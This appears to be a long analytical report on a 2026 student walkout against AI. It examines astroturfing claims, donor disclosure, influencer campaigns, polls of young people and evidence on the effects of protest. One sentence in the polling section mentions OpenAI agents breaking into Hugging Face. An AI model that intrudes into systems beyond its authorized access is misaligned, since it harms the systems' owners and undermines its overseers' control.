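Some researchers treat central coordination as another sign of astroturfing, but it is a poor test because real movements coordinate too. ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) warns that sorting opposition to AI into "organic" and "coordinated" could discredit any critic, and that people with valid concerns may keep quiet for fear of looking like foreign agents. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire used a similar distinction against opponents of data centers. It cited a report that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to groups such as 350.org and the Sierra Club, which pass some of their money to local affiliates. The donations could pay for a lot of organizing,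 but they do not show that residents' objections to a data center were insincere.

### Paying an organizer and paying a crowd

Paid organizers are common in American politics. A union trying to represent warehouse workers sends staff paid from existing members' dues. They find workers the others trust, help them form a committee and rehearse answers to the employer's arguments. The workers then usually vote by secret ballot, and the staff's salaries do not make the result fake. Election campaigns hire field organizers to recruit volunteers to knock on doors. Climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement employ national staff, while volunteers run many of the local events. In the early 1960s, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee paid its field secretaries about $10 a week to organize Black communities in the South. Irreplaceable pays $2,000 a week for the same kind of work, which is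 far more even after inflation.

Paying the crowd is different from paying organizers because the size of a crowd is evidence of how many people care. Unpaid students who walk out show that they care enough to give up an afternoon and risk an unexcused absence. If someone pays them to come, they may only want the money. In New Orleans, actors received about $60 each, or $200 for giving a speech, to attend city council hearings in 2017 and 2018 in support of a gas plant that the power company Entergy wanted to build. Entergy blamed a subcontractor, but the council's investigators concluded that the company knew or should have known, and the council fined it $5 million.

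Paid organizing makes turnout somewhat harder to interpret. A walkout whose leaders have a professional coach will usually draw more students than one whose leaders don't, so turnout partly reflects the organizers' skill. Two equally popular causes can draw very different crowds if only one can afford staff.

Alloing and colleagues count paid participants as an inauthentic public. Irreplaceable's contractors work for the sponsor, so they would fit that description only if they posed as ordinary students. Nobody has shown that any of them did.

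### How Irreplaceable does on each test

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sponsor hide its role? | Partly | Irreplaceable put its name on the walkout but has not named its donors |
| Are the participants real? | Yes | Reporters interviewed and photographed them |
| Did anyone pay them to take part? | No evidence of it | The advertised pay was for organizers |
| Do they hold the views they express? | Apparently yes | Students gave their own reasons, which often had little to do with extinction |
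| Who sets the demands? | Mostly Irreplaceable | It chose the slogan and its three aims before the planned coalition had met |
| Does a hidden sponsor control the group? | Unknown | Neither its funding nor the current role of CAIS is public |

A photograph in *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Finley Williams, 2026), published by Truthout, shows students from LaGuardia High School rallying outside Lincoln Center in New York on 20 October. Wise described a plan for colleges, so the presence of high school students is some evidence that the walkout spread beyond the places where Irreplaceable had planned to pay organizers. However, a partner group or an employee could still have contacted those students.

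Irreplaceable's leaders have already chosen its three aims, so the coalition that is supposed to write a federal agenda in 2027 will start with the main headings already set. Supporters can donate, sign up for text messages or host a walkout, but the home page offers no way to vote on the aims. Union members, by contrast, elect their officers and usually vote on contracts. Irreplaceable is therefore less democratic than the phrase "people-powered movement" suggests. Many advocacy groups work this way, though, and students could read the demand before deciding whether to walk out.

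The unnamed donors are the group's main weakness on these tests. A hidden sponsor matters most when knowing about it would change people's minds about joining. Someone who joined Friends of Glass to help the environment might well leave on learning that bottle makers were behind it. A student would be much less surprised to learn that Irreplaceable, which warns of extinction, was started at CAIS by people worried about extinction. Some students would still object, perhaps because they distrust effective altruism or remember FTX, and the group could easily have let them decide for themselves.

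By Walker's definition, the walkout would be astroturf if CAIS or a single donor had paid for and directed it while Irreplaceable presented itself as "everyday Americans, coming together". Nobody has shown that this happened. If any unreported funding makes a protest astroturf, the word probably fits the walkout, but it also fits a large share of American advocacy groups. The walkout was a professionally organized protest with undisclosed funders, and the skeptic whom Wise cited claimed more than the evidence supports.

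### What the law requires donors and groups to disclose

Irreplaceable has not named its donors, which is legal, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may learn some of the names. If the Education Fund is a 501(c)(3) charity, it generally has to tell the IRS who gave it $5,000 or more. If the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) group, a May 2020 rule requires it to report only the size of each large gift and keep the names in its own records.

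The remaining duty on charities is also being challenged in a lawsuit against the IRS by the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank. The free-speech group FIRE supported the lawsuit in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiff Appellee* (2025).

Congress is stricter about elections, where super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but must name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes AI safety groups for obscuring the sources of their election money by routing it through a 501(c)(4), and notes that their main opponent, Leading the Future, discloses all of its donors. This criticism is fairly good evidence because Transformer's main funder is the EA grantmaker that supported CAIS. But the super PAC disclosure rules do not apply to a protest that endorses no candidate. Federal lobbying law does not require such a protest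 to name its donors either, because it covers contact with officials, not appeals to the public.

The rules on foreign money are also uneven. Congress banned foreign nationals from influencing elections more than 40 years ago, but Sutherland (2026), who leads a conservative watchdog group, told a House committee that the equivalent law for policy nonprofits was "virtually nonexistent". A foreign donor could probably have legally helped pay for the walkout, but there is no evidence that one did.

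Irreplaceable's first tax returns are expected in 2027, but might not appear until 2028 if its accounting year ends in the summer. It may not file separately at all. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that a group called Digital First was a project of another nonprofit, American Resolve. A vice president of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory had set up American Resolve in 2022, and over the next two years more than 75% of its spending went to that firm. American Resolve's filings showed where the money went, but only long after the group had spent it.

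Pass-through nonprofits make donors even harder to trace. O'Neil, a witness from the conservative Daily Signal Institute, told the House Judiciary Committee that a large service workers' union gave $1.6 million to the New Venture Fund between 2013 and 2022. That fund supports many projects without showing which donor paid for which project. If Irreplaceable's money came through a fund like this, everyone involved could file complete returns without revealing the original donor.

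### Build American AI's vendors and influencers

Build American AI, a pro-industry nonprofit, can also keep its donors private. One important backer, the super PAC Leading the Future, is publicly known. The super PAC's own donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Transformer, Build American AI almost certainly has other donors. It therefore differs little from Irreplaceable in its use of unnamed donors, but it differs more in who appeared to be speaking.

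The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston's group, The Midas Project, uncovered a network of anonymous accounts tied to people connected to Leading the Future. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the accounts posted calls for violence that seemed to come from AI critics, attacked lawmakers and mocked the industry's opponents with pictures of people with Down syndrome. Almost everyone who spread the posts was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its leader, Josh Vlasto. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so its wording is not neutral, but Build American AI has confirmed that a vendor ran the accounts.

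These accounts hid their sponsor, posed as critics who did not exist, and expressed views opposite to what the people behind them wanted. Astroturfing usually means faking support for one's own side. These accounts faked extremism on the other side, so "false flag" is the more exact term, but they also fit Alloing and colleagues' broader definition of astroturfing, which includes pretending to belong to another group.

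It is less clear how much Build American AI knew. In a separate case, Obsolete reported that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear industry critics. Leading the Future replied that it had been unaware of the platform and that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it. Either case could be an honest oversight, but together they suggest that nobody was checking the vendors' work carefully. The New Orleans investigators made roughly the same complaint about Entergy.

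Build American AI also recruited influencers through SM4, a marketing agency, to portray Chinese progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to a WIRED report reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). One sample message began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" An influencer who posted it would have been presenting an agency's script as a personal discovery. WIRED's reporter learned of the campaign when SM4 invited her to take part.

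Model Republic reported larger campaigns in November. It found at least two dozen on AI, apparently organized by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers when their followers click a link, sign up or donate. The influencers' links went through a tracking address that identified the influencer and the campaign, and many of the destination pages recorded Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

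This is strong circumstantial evidence of payment, but it doesn't prove that any particular post was paid for, and it is weaker evidence of who the clients were. One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, which is ordinary advertising. Most of the others gave no sign of payment, and "astroturf" is a fair word for them if the influencers were paid. The influencers are real people and may have believed what they posted, but their followers could not tell whether they had been paid to post it. Much of this was probably legal, because the federal rules on disclosing paid endorsements mainly cover products, and in 2023 the Federal Election Commission declined to require influencers to disclose payments for political posts.

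The fairest comparison with the walkout is Build American AI's list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar a name. Irreplaceable also paid to find supporters, and in both cases the supporters were presumably real and unpaid. If paying to find supporters makes one campaign astroturf, it makes the other astroturf too. But the list is weaker evidence of public feeling, because signing up online takes a few seconds and carries none of the risk of leaving class.

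### Humans First

Humans First, the group courting conservatives, resembles Irreplaceable more closely. It promises to put the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people". According to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California while working at CAIS, and its website does not mention them. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, was a co-founder, though the group now calls him a senior fellow.

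The Dossier, which accuses Humans First of hiding its backers, is openly hostile and has an interest in the dispute. Its founder, Jordan Schachtel, is senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the pro-industry group that has Sacks's blessing. Model Republic found that the influencer campaigns had promoted Schachtel's articles, so influencers were probably paid to spread his work. These ties are a good reason to check The Dossier's claims, but the claims may still be true. Incorporation papers are public records, and the Washington Examiner also reported that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins.

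The Dossier's evidence about money has the same gap as Wise's. It cites Coefficient Giving's grants to CAIS but does not document a payment from CAIS to Humans First. It also claims that the group's real purpose is censorship but cites no statement from the founders saying so.

The Dossier's best evidence of fakery is that before Humans First rebranded, its Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from EA-aligned organizations. If so, "astroturf" was a fair description of the group at that stage, because it presented a few professionals as a popular movement, even if all of them sincerely feared AI. The word does not fit the group's later supporters well. The Dossier itself allows that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincerely skeptical of AI, and complains that the organizers "harvested" views they had not created, which organizers of real movements also do. Whether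 Humans First is now a front for CAIS depends on who pays for it and who makes its decisions, neither of which is public.

If The Dossier's account of the incorporation is right, people at CAIS helped start a group aimed at conservatives. That would make it easier to believe the forum biography's statement that Irreplaceable, a mostly progressive group, also originated at CAIS. It would also make the omission of CAIS from both groups' recruiting material look more like a deliberate choice.

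## Who turned out on October 20 and what students think of AI

The crowds on 20 October were small wherever a reporter estimated their size. Dozens of people turned out at SUNY Purchase and in Boston, and about two dozen in San Francisco. "Dozens" could mean 24 people or nearly 100, so the three crowds together probably came to between 70 and 220. The reporters didn't attribute any of the figures to the police or the organizers, so they probably made the estimates themselves. With crowds this small, the estimates are unlikely to be far off.

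### The rallies, site by site

SUNY Purchase is a public college of about 3,000 students in the suburbs north of New York City, best known for its arts programs. Art students have a particular reason to object to AI, since AI companies use artists' work. News 12 Westchester reported that the students who walked out came from different majors, which makes the turnout slightly better evidence of student opinion in general. But at most about 3% of the college took part.

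The seniors interviewed there worried about coding and other entry-level jobs, and about AI's effects on learning and cognitive development. At Fordham, a private university in New York City, a freshman called AI dangerous and unregulated. News 12 did not estimate the size of the Fordham crowd.

High school students also took part in New York, where students from LaGuardia, a public arts school, rallied outside neighboring Lincoln Center. A photograph of them accompanies an article in which Williams reports students' complaints that AI companies are luring poorer, understaffed schools into spending scarce money on AI. That complaint is about school budgets and does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

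In Boston, the main speaker named in the press was Matt Bach, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association. Speaking on the State House steps with students on either side, he told the crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors" and called for "schools, not screens" (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally*, 2026). Irreplaceable's list of national partners included no teachers' union, so the Boston event had support from outside that list. The protesters there also asked the government to freeze "frontier AI", a more precise demand than the national slogan.

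The organizers had reason to hope for a large crowd in Boston. They expected students from seven universities and colleges, which together enroll more than 100,000 people, and they chose a central meeting place. Even if everyone in a crowd of dozens were a student at one of these schools, that would be fewer than one in a thousand of those enrolled. People may have come and gone during the two hours scheduled for the rally, so total attendance could have been somewhat higher than the number present at any one time.

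The San Francisco rally is the weakest evidence of student opinion. It took place outside an OpenAI office in the Bayview district, away from any large campus, and KQED described the participants as activists. Both speakers it identified represented groups that had organized or sponsored the walkout. Some of the two dozen protesters may have been students, but it would be a mistake to assume they all were.

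Students at San Diego State University also protested that day, though possibly not as part of the walkout. They wanted the California State University system to cancel a three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI, according to *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026). The date suggests a connection, but their demand was different, and the university could meet it without Congress. The contract costs less than $30 a year for each of the system's roughly 460,000 students, so money alone probably doesn't explain the protest. Protesters carried signs about a wide range of concerns with AI.

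### What would a freeze have fixed?

A freeze would address some participants' concerns much more than others. It would most help the person worried about entry-level jobs, because each more capable model can take over more of the work that graduates are hired to do, though it would not protect jobs that existing models can already do. It would do even less for the student who thinks classmates can no longer write a basic essay, since those classmates would keep their current chatbots. Teachers who dislike AI investors' influence in schools would need changes in purchasing and classroom rules.

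Some of the students who attended may not have supported a freeze. News 12 reported that the students were calling for stronger regulations and the organizers were calling for a freeze, and someone could easily want stronger regulations without a freeze. People often join a protest because it is the nearest available way to express a general complaint. The students may still have understood what they were asking for, since a freeze would at least stop some of these problems from growing.

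None of the reasons students gave News 12 was explicitly about extinction, though the Fordham freshman's word "dangerous" might have included it. A few interviews cannot show how common that fear was, because reporters choose which remarks to use and a local television station may prefer worries its viewers share. The planned themes in Boston were similarly broad. *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026), a preview published the day before, described students and professors who wanted to raise awareness of the risks to their community, lives and jobs. "Black box" is a common term for AI systems that even their developers cannot fully explain.

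### Fifty places and the goal of 100 colleges

Irreplaceable seems to have fallen well short of its goal of walkouts at more than 100 colleges. On 14 October, six days before the event, it told supporters that "sites are being confirmed now". Two days later, its walkout page listed 19 colleges and three community gatherings, all marked "details coming soon", and every sign-up link led to the same event page. Local organizers may have settled the details elsewhere, but students could not have learned from the list when or where to go.

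The 19 colleges were also unevenly spread. Five were in Massachusetts and four in Maryland, and the others included large public universities such as Michigan, Rutgers and Wisconsin. The list had no site in New York, California or Florida, although KQED reported rallies in all three. SUNY Purchase and Fordham were missing. So were Harvard and Tufts, which organizers had told Boston 25 News to expect. Those four bring the total to 23 colleges that joined or planned to join. The true number was probably higher, since organizers were evidently still adding sites.

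The only national figure comes from KQED, which reported walkouts in 50 "cities and college campuses" without giving a source. A reporter in San Francisco could not have checked 50 places in one afternoon, so the number most likely came from Irreplaceable. Organizers have a reason to report a high number, and they may include places where someone signed up to host a walkout but few people came.

Even if all 50 were campuses, the campaign would have reached only half its goal, and KQED's wording indicates that some were cities. This comparison is slightly unfair to the organizers, because students from seven colleges were supposed to attend the Boston rally alone. If other city rallies also drew from several colleges, the number of colleges with at least one participant could have been well above the number of sites. However, the original plan was for walkouts at the colleges themselves, which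 would have been a much bigger achievement than a few students from each college taking the subway to a rally downtown.

Nobody seems to have published a national headcount. If 50 sites each drew between 24 and 75 people, the total would have been about 1,200 to 3,750. This rough estimate assumes that the three crowds with reported sizes were typical. Reporters tend to go where they expect people to gather, so the sites they skipped were probably smaller on average. One large crowd at a campus such as Michigan could have raised the total considerably, but a crowd of several hundred would probably have attracted a local reporter. Even the upper figure would be only about one in 5,000 of the roughly 19 million college students in the United States.

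Walkouts may have happened at many of the listed colleges even though most have no press reports of one. A protest of twenty students might get a paragraph in the campus newspaper and no other coverage. The Crowd Counting Consortium, an academic project that collects reports of American protests and records high and low estimates of their size, would be a better source than the organizers or a handful of local stations. Dated photographs from each site would also help.

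By comparison, the Sunrise Movement reported more than a thousand students at its walkouts on four Washington campuses. If that figure, also from organizers, is right, those walkouts drew several times as many people as the three measured AI rallies combined. But Sunrise had existed for years and was protesting soldiers in the students' own city, while Irreplaceable was less than two months old and was protesting a technology that most of the students were using. Under those conditions, dozens of students at a small college is a reasonable start, though not a mass protest.

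The press coverage was also mostly local. Public broadcasters in San Francisco, Boston and San Diego, local television stations and a Massachusetts news service reported on that day's protests or the plans for them. Some of the more impressive details come from stories published before the walkout. Boston 25 News, for example, attributed its list of seven schools to organizers, but a reader who saw only that story might well have pictured a much larger crowd than the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported.

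### What young people told pollsters

Protest turnout is a poor measure of what students in general think, because protests mostly attract people who feel strongly and have time to attend. Surveys are much better. Gallup, the Pew Research Center and Harvard's Institute of Politics, which runs the Harvard Youth Poll, all asked young Americans about AI in the 18 months before Irreplaceable launched. Gallup did so twice for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, a firm that invests in education technology.

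| Survey | When | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2025 | 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 | 41% said AI made them anxious, 36% excited, 27% hopeful, 22% angry |
| Pew | June 2025 | 5,023 adults, with separate results for those under 30 | 61% of those under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively |
| Harvard Youth Poll | November 2025 | 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 | 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects |
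| Gallup | Early 2026 | About 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 | 22% said AI made them excited, 18% hopeful, 31% angry |

The most striking result is that the share who felt excited fell by 14 points between the two Gallup surveys, about a year apart, while the share who felt angry rose by nine. Respondents could report more than one feeling, so the four groups can overlap. The two samples covered slightly different ages, but that difference is too small to explain the change. GSV Ventures would presumably have preferred growing enthusiasm, which makes it less likely that anyone shaped the survey to produce this result.

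Worry about jobs was common. In the Harvard poll, more young people saw AI as a threat to their prospects than saw immigration as one (31%). The poll also found that 44% expected AI to take away opportunities, while 14% expected it to create more. The SUNY Purchase senior who worried about coding jobs therefore expressed something close to the majority view among people of that age.

The worry about learning was about as widespread. Pew found that 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would damage creative thinking, compared with 42% of those over 65. Younger people may have seen more of its effects at school. In the same survey, 58% of those under 30 thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

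Pollsters have asked students about extinction much less often. The best evidence comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, for which Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues asked 326 undergraduates about AI in the spring of 2024. Half were worried about their job prospects, and 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a statement worded much like CAIS's Statement on AI Risk.

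That is a surprisingly high share for a view that people often call eccentric. But Harvard students are not typical of American students, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. A student who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority might also still rank it far below rent, grades and finding a job. The survey shows that many students accepted the argument when someone put it to them, but not that they would have raised it themselves.

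All of these surveys were done before the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. Students probably became more worried about catastrophe in September 2026, as the public did, and a survey from that month would be the best way to measure the increase.

### Support for rules and support for a halt

Many more people want rules for AI than want to stop it, though some surveys make it hard to tell the two groups apart. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

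Irreplaceable could fairly cite this result as evidence of support for "a slowdown", but not for a freeze. Respondents accepted some delay in exchange for safety rules, which does not mean they want AI development to stop.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a halt. The institute is an advocacy group best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. But the question was only about systems beyond human ability, a narrower target than the walkout's, and the institute has a clear interest in the answer. Ideally, a neutral pollster would ask about a freeze directly, mention the delay to medicines and the possibility that China would carry on,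 and see how many people still supported it.

Both surveys were of adults of all ages, so neither shows how students would answer. Young people might favor a halt more than their parents do because they fear for their jobs, or less because they depend on AI for coursework. Until someone surveys a good sample of students, neither the organizers nor their opponents can say whether most students want a freeze.

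### Students who use AI every week

Most students also regularly use products from the companies they criticize. In an April 2026 study by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, cited by the Indian news site ThePrint (2026), 57% of American college students said they used AI for coursework at least weekly, and about one in five said they used it daily. Among the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, almost 90% used generative AI. In a Pew survey of teenagers from the autumn of 2025, just over half had used chatbots for help with schoolwork.

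A student can use ChatGPT to check a proof and support the freeze without being a hypocrite, because the freeze would stop companies from building more powerful systems but leave ChatGPT available. Similarly, people who drive to work can consistently support limits on car exhaust. An accusation of hypocrisy is fairer against a protester who wants existing chatbots banned from classrooms but uses one to write an essay at home.

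Competition probably explains some of the students' AI use. A student who writes every essay unaided may get lower grades than a classmate who uses AI, and may enter the job market without a skill employers ask for. So each student has a reason to use AI, even if most would prefer that nobody did. Coxon had described much the same problem among AI companies.

A simpler possibility is that the users and the critics are mostly different people. National averages can't rule this out. If half of young people use AI weekly and a third are angry about it, the two groups could overlap a great deal or hardly at all. But at least some people probably became less enthusiastic while continuing to use AI. In Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of young people who used it at least weekly held steady at about half, while excitement fell sharply. If most of the critics had stopped using it, use should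 have fallen too.

Students' heavy use of AI still limits what they are likely to support. A law that made their usual chatbot worse or more expensive would annoy many of the people Irreplaceable hopes to recruit, but they would notice little immediate change if the law only stopped companies from training much larger models. The group would be wise to make that distinction early.

### Opinions older than the campaign

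Students held most of the views voiced on 20 October before Irreplaceable existed, so its organizers could not have instilled them. The Harvard poll came nine months before the group's launch and the Pew survey came more than a year before it. Gallup had recorded the rise in anger by the spring.

On 8 May, at a University of Central Florida graduation ceremony, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield compared the rise of AI to the industrial revolution. According to ThePrint, most of the audience booed, and some people shouted "AI sucks". A graduation audience includes parents and friends, so the booing was not purely a student reaction. But nobody had asked the audience to protest, and it was probably much larger than any crowd reporters described on 20 October.

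Students at Harvard and MIT had formed AI safety groups years before the walkout, and Open Philanthropy's grants helped support their work. So where students already worried about extinction, EA money may have contributed. Such groups are much less likely to have created the fear of unemployment, which young people could pick up from job listings, older friends or the executives who keep predicting that AI will replace entry-level workers.

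The campaign's clearest contribution was the demand for a freeze. Students angry about jobs or schooling could have asked for other things, such as a tax on automation, stricter classroom rules or, as in San Diego, the end of a contract. Irreplaceable gave them a date and a single national demand. The surveys make it easy to believe the students who came were sincere, but they also make the small crowds more disappointing for the organizers, because tens of millions of young Americans already shared some of the worries the walkout was meant to express.

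## Whether student protest helps or hurts the effort to slow AI

AI safety advocates, many of them in or near EA, disagree about whether they should want those millions of worried people to protest. For most of the field's history, advocates worked within institutions, taking research jobs at AI companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. In a mass movement, they would have to work alongside people who became involved for other reasons and might have different goals.

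### The inside game and the crowd

The inside approach had some success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which describes the debate as of late 2025, lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and some requirements in the EU's AI Act among the approach's results. But President Trump rescinded the order, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law, and the companies kept racing to develop AI.

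Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, concluded from his early career in environmental policy that campaigners should not trust an industry or let it set the narrative. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support and beat an industry "deeply embedded in the economy". That example is little comfort to anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030, because the campaign took 20 years to ban the trade and it took about 30 more to end slavery.

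Three weeks after the walkout, Katja Grace wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that some of her peers seem to regard the public as a "wild and crazy god one could awaken". She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident. If she is right, a crude slogan does little harm. But a popular campaign could also win a law that looks tough without restricting the dangerous work, such as a ban on new data centers that lets companies train larger models in existing ones.

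Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, opposes a mass movement for roughly that reason. He expects "reductive overtones" to take it over and unworkable proposals to follow. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. His example was data centers' water use, which signs outside OpenAI's office also mentioned on 20 October.

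Allies can support the same law without agreeing about water, but they do need some common goal. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI and social movements for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks the climate movement's many factions hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and people who fear extinction have no such shared goal. Rogers suggests that they meet regularly until they find one, which is close to what Irreplaceable plans for 2027. The walkout started with an announced goal, and some of the students who came seem to have wanted something else.

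People who sympathize with mass protest also worry about partisanship. De Simone says that climate change became polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". The risk of polarization is probably the most serious objection to the walkout, because its coalition leaned heavily left and a freeze would need votes from both parties. There are early signs of a partisan split. In September Lovely recommended the nuclear freeze movement as a model in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. In December the conservative *National Review* published a reply of sorts, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), which revived Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Two magazine articles are weak evidence about voters, though, and some of Trump's closest allies are also alarmed about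 AI.

A precise demand can attract people whom a vague one would repel, as it attracted Sloan in July, but it doesn't guarantee a clear protest. At a November rally against recursive self-improvement, timed to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, some signs carried jokes that only insiders would understand, and one reproached the company for breaking a promise. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only self-improving AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that the rally would look to a reporter like "a family squabble". Students who fear for their jobs and have no friends at Anthropic are less likely to give that impression.

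### The radical fringe

Another worry is that Stop AI's methods could discredit more moderate groups. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for nonviolent lawbreaking. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a senior Stop AI member reportedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht had already warned that seeking popular support would tie reasonable organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters".

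By the time of the walkout, the movement also had its first prisoner, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher who had refused to leave a blockade she helped organize at OpenAI's entrance. Holdo (2026) writes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that the district attorney welcomed the verdict as a rejection of protesters who endanger the public. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who has long warned about AI, found it farcical that she went to jail while the executives who say their products might cause extinction did not. People who already agreed with Tegmark probably admired her more afterward, but it is harder to know what anyone else thought.

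Rogers says that a radical fringe can help a cause by drawing attention to it or damage the whole movement, particularly if someone turns to violence. Her example of a fringe that helped is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads and made itself unpopular. Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy, though one success does not show how often this happens. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, studied Last Generation, a German group that blocked roads and covered public structures in orange paint. Streyczek compared survey answers by when and where the protests took place and found that they had no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party.

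These risks apply less to the walkout, where the students' main offense was missing class. Irreplaceable could still suffer for what other groups do, because most people who hear about a blockade won't know which organization planned it.

### A divided movement and the idea of an EA agenda

The dispute is evidence against the view that EA has a single plan and that the walkout was part of it. PauseAI had to argue for protest on effective altruists' own forum, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A commenter on that post said the group had money only until October. One of the best-known protest groups would probably not be so short of funds if EA's main donors had settled on mass protest.

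Student effective altruists have also tended to respond to AI risk by changing careers. When a new student at the University of Pennsylvania looked for the campus EA group in 2024, all of its former organizers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*. He revived the club and began to consider the same career. Brian Berkey, a professor at the university who came to the movement through Singer's essay on global poverty, thinks the turn toward AI makes EA less appealing to the public. Berkey and the club's president disagree about the cause itself rather than how to campaign for it.

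The wider debate is also split among many competing factions rather than two sides, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's (2026) guide for NPR. A few people near EA could still have planned the walkout together, but they would have been acting against the advice of others in the same circles.

### The Tea Party and the rain

The advocates disagree partly about a factual question, whether protest changes votes and laws. The effect is hard to measure because a county full of angry conservatives would have had a large Tea Party rally in 2009 and a large Republican vote in 2010 even if the rally had achieved nothing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where it didn't.

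The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Its first big day was 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. Opponents called it astroturf too, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that April, and well-funded national groups such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity were helping to organize it.

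Madestam and colleagues divided 2,758 counties into the 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day and those that had less. Because some places are wetter in April than others, they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain and adjusted for population, income, race, unemployment and past votes. Among such counties, whether it rained that day was close to random. As a check, they confirmed that the rain did not predict how the counties had voted in 2008.

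Rain roughly halved attendance, so the researchers could treat the rainy counties as places where chance had made the protest smaller, and see what happened there over the next year and a half.

| Outcome | Average | Gain where it stayed dry in April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| People at the 2009 rallies | 0.161% of the population | 0.082 points |
| Local Tea Party organizers in 2010 | 0.058% of the population | 0.0077 points |
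| People at the 2010 rallies | 0.070% of the population | 0.065 points |
| Donations to one Tea Party committee in 2010 | $0.008 per person | $0.0011 per person |

Dry weather added 0.082 points to attendance in 2009 and 0.065 points in 2010. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.8, so ten extra protesters at the first rally led to about eight extra a year later. By the same method, an extra 0.1% of the population protesting in 2009 raised the Republican share of the 2010 House vote by 1.9 percentage points. House members also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire where it had stayed dry.

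The division is valid only if rain affected later politics solely by changing the number of protesters. If rain might also have made the rallies miserable for those who came, or kept reporters away, then each protester's effect would be smaller than the estimate, although the dry rallies would still have changed something. A storm also covers many counties at once, so the 2,758 counties amount to far fewer than 2,758 separate experiments. Madestam and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the rain from other days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. None of those days produced as large a combined effect, so the original result is less likely to be due to chance.

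They doubt that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians what people already believed, because the rallies' influence did not fade as polls and other information arrived, and the effects were very local. More likely, people met at a rally, formed a group and then recruited their neighbors.

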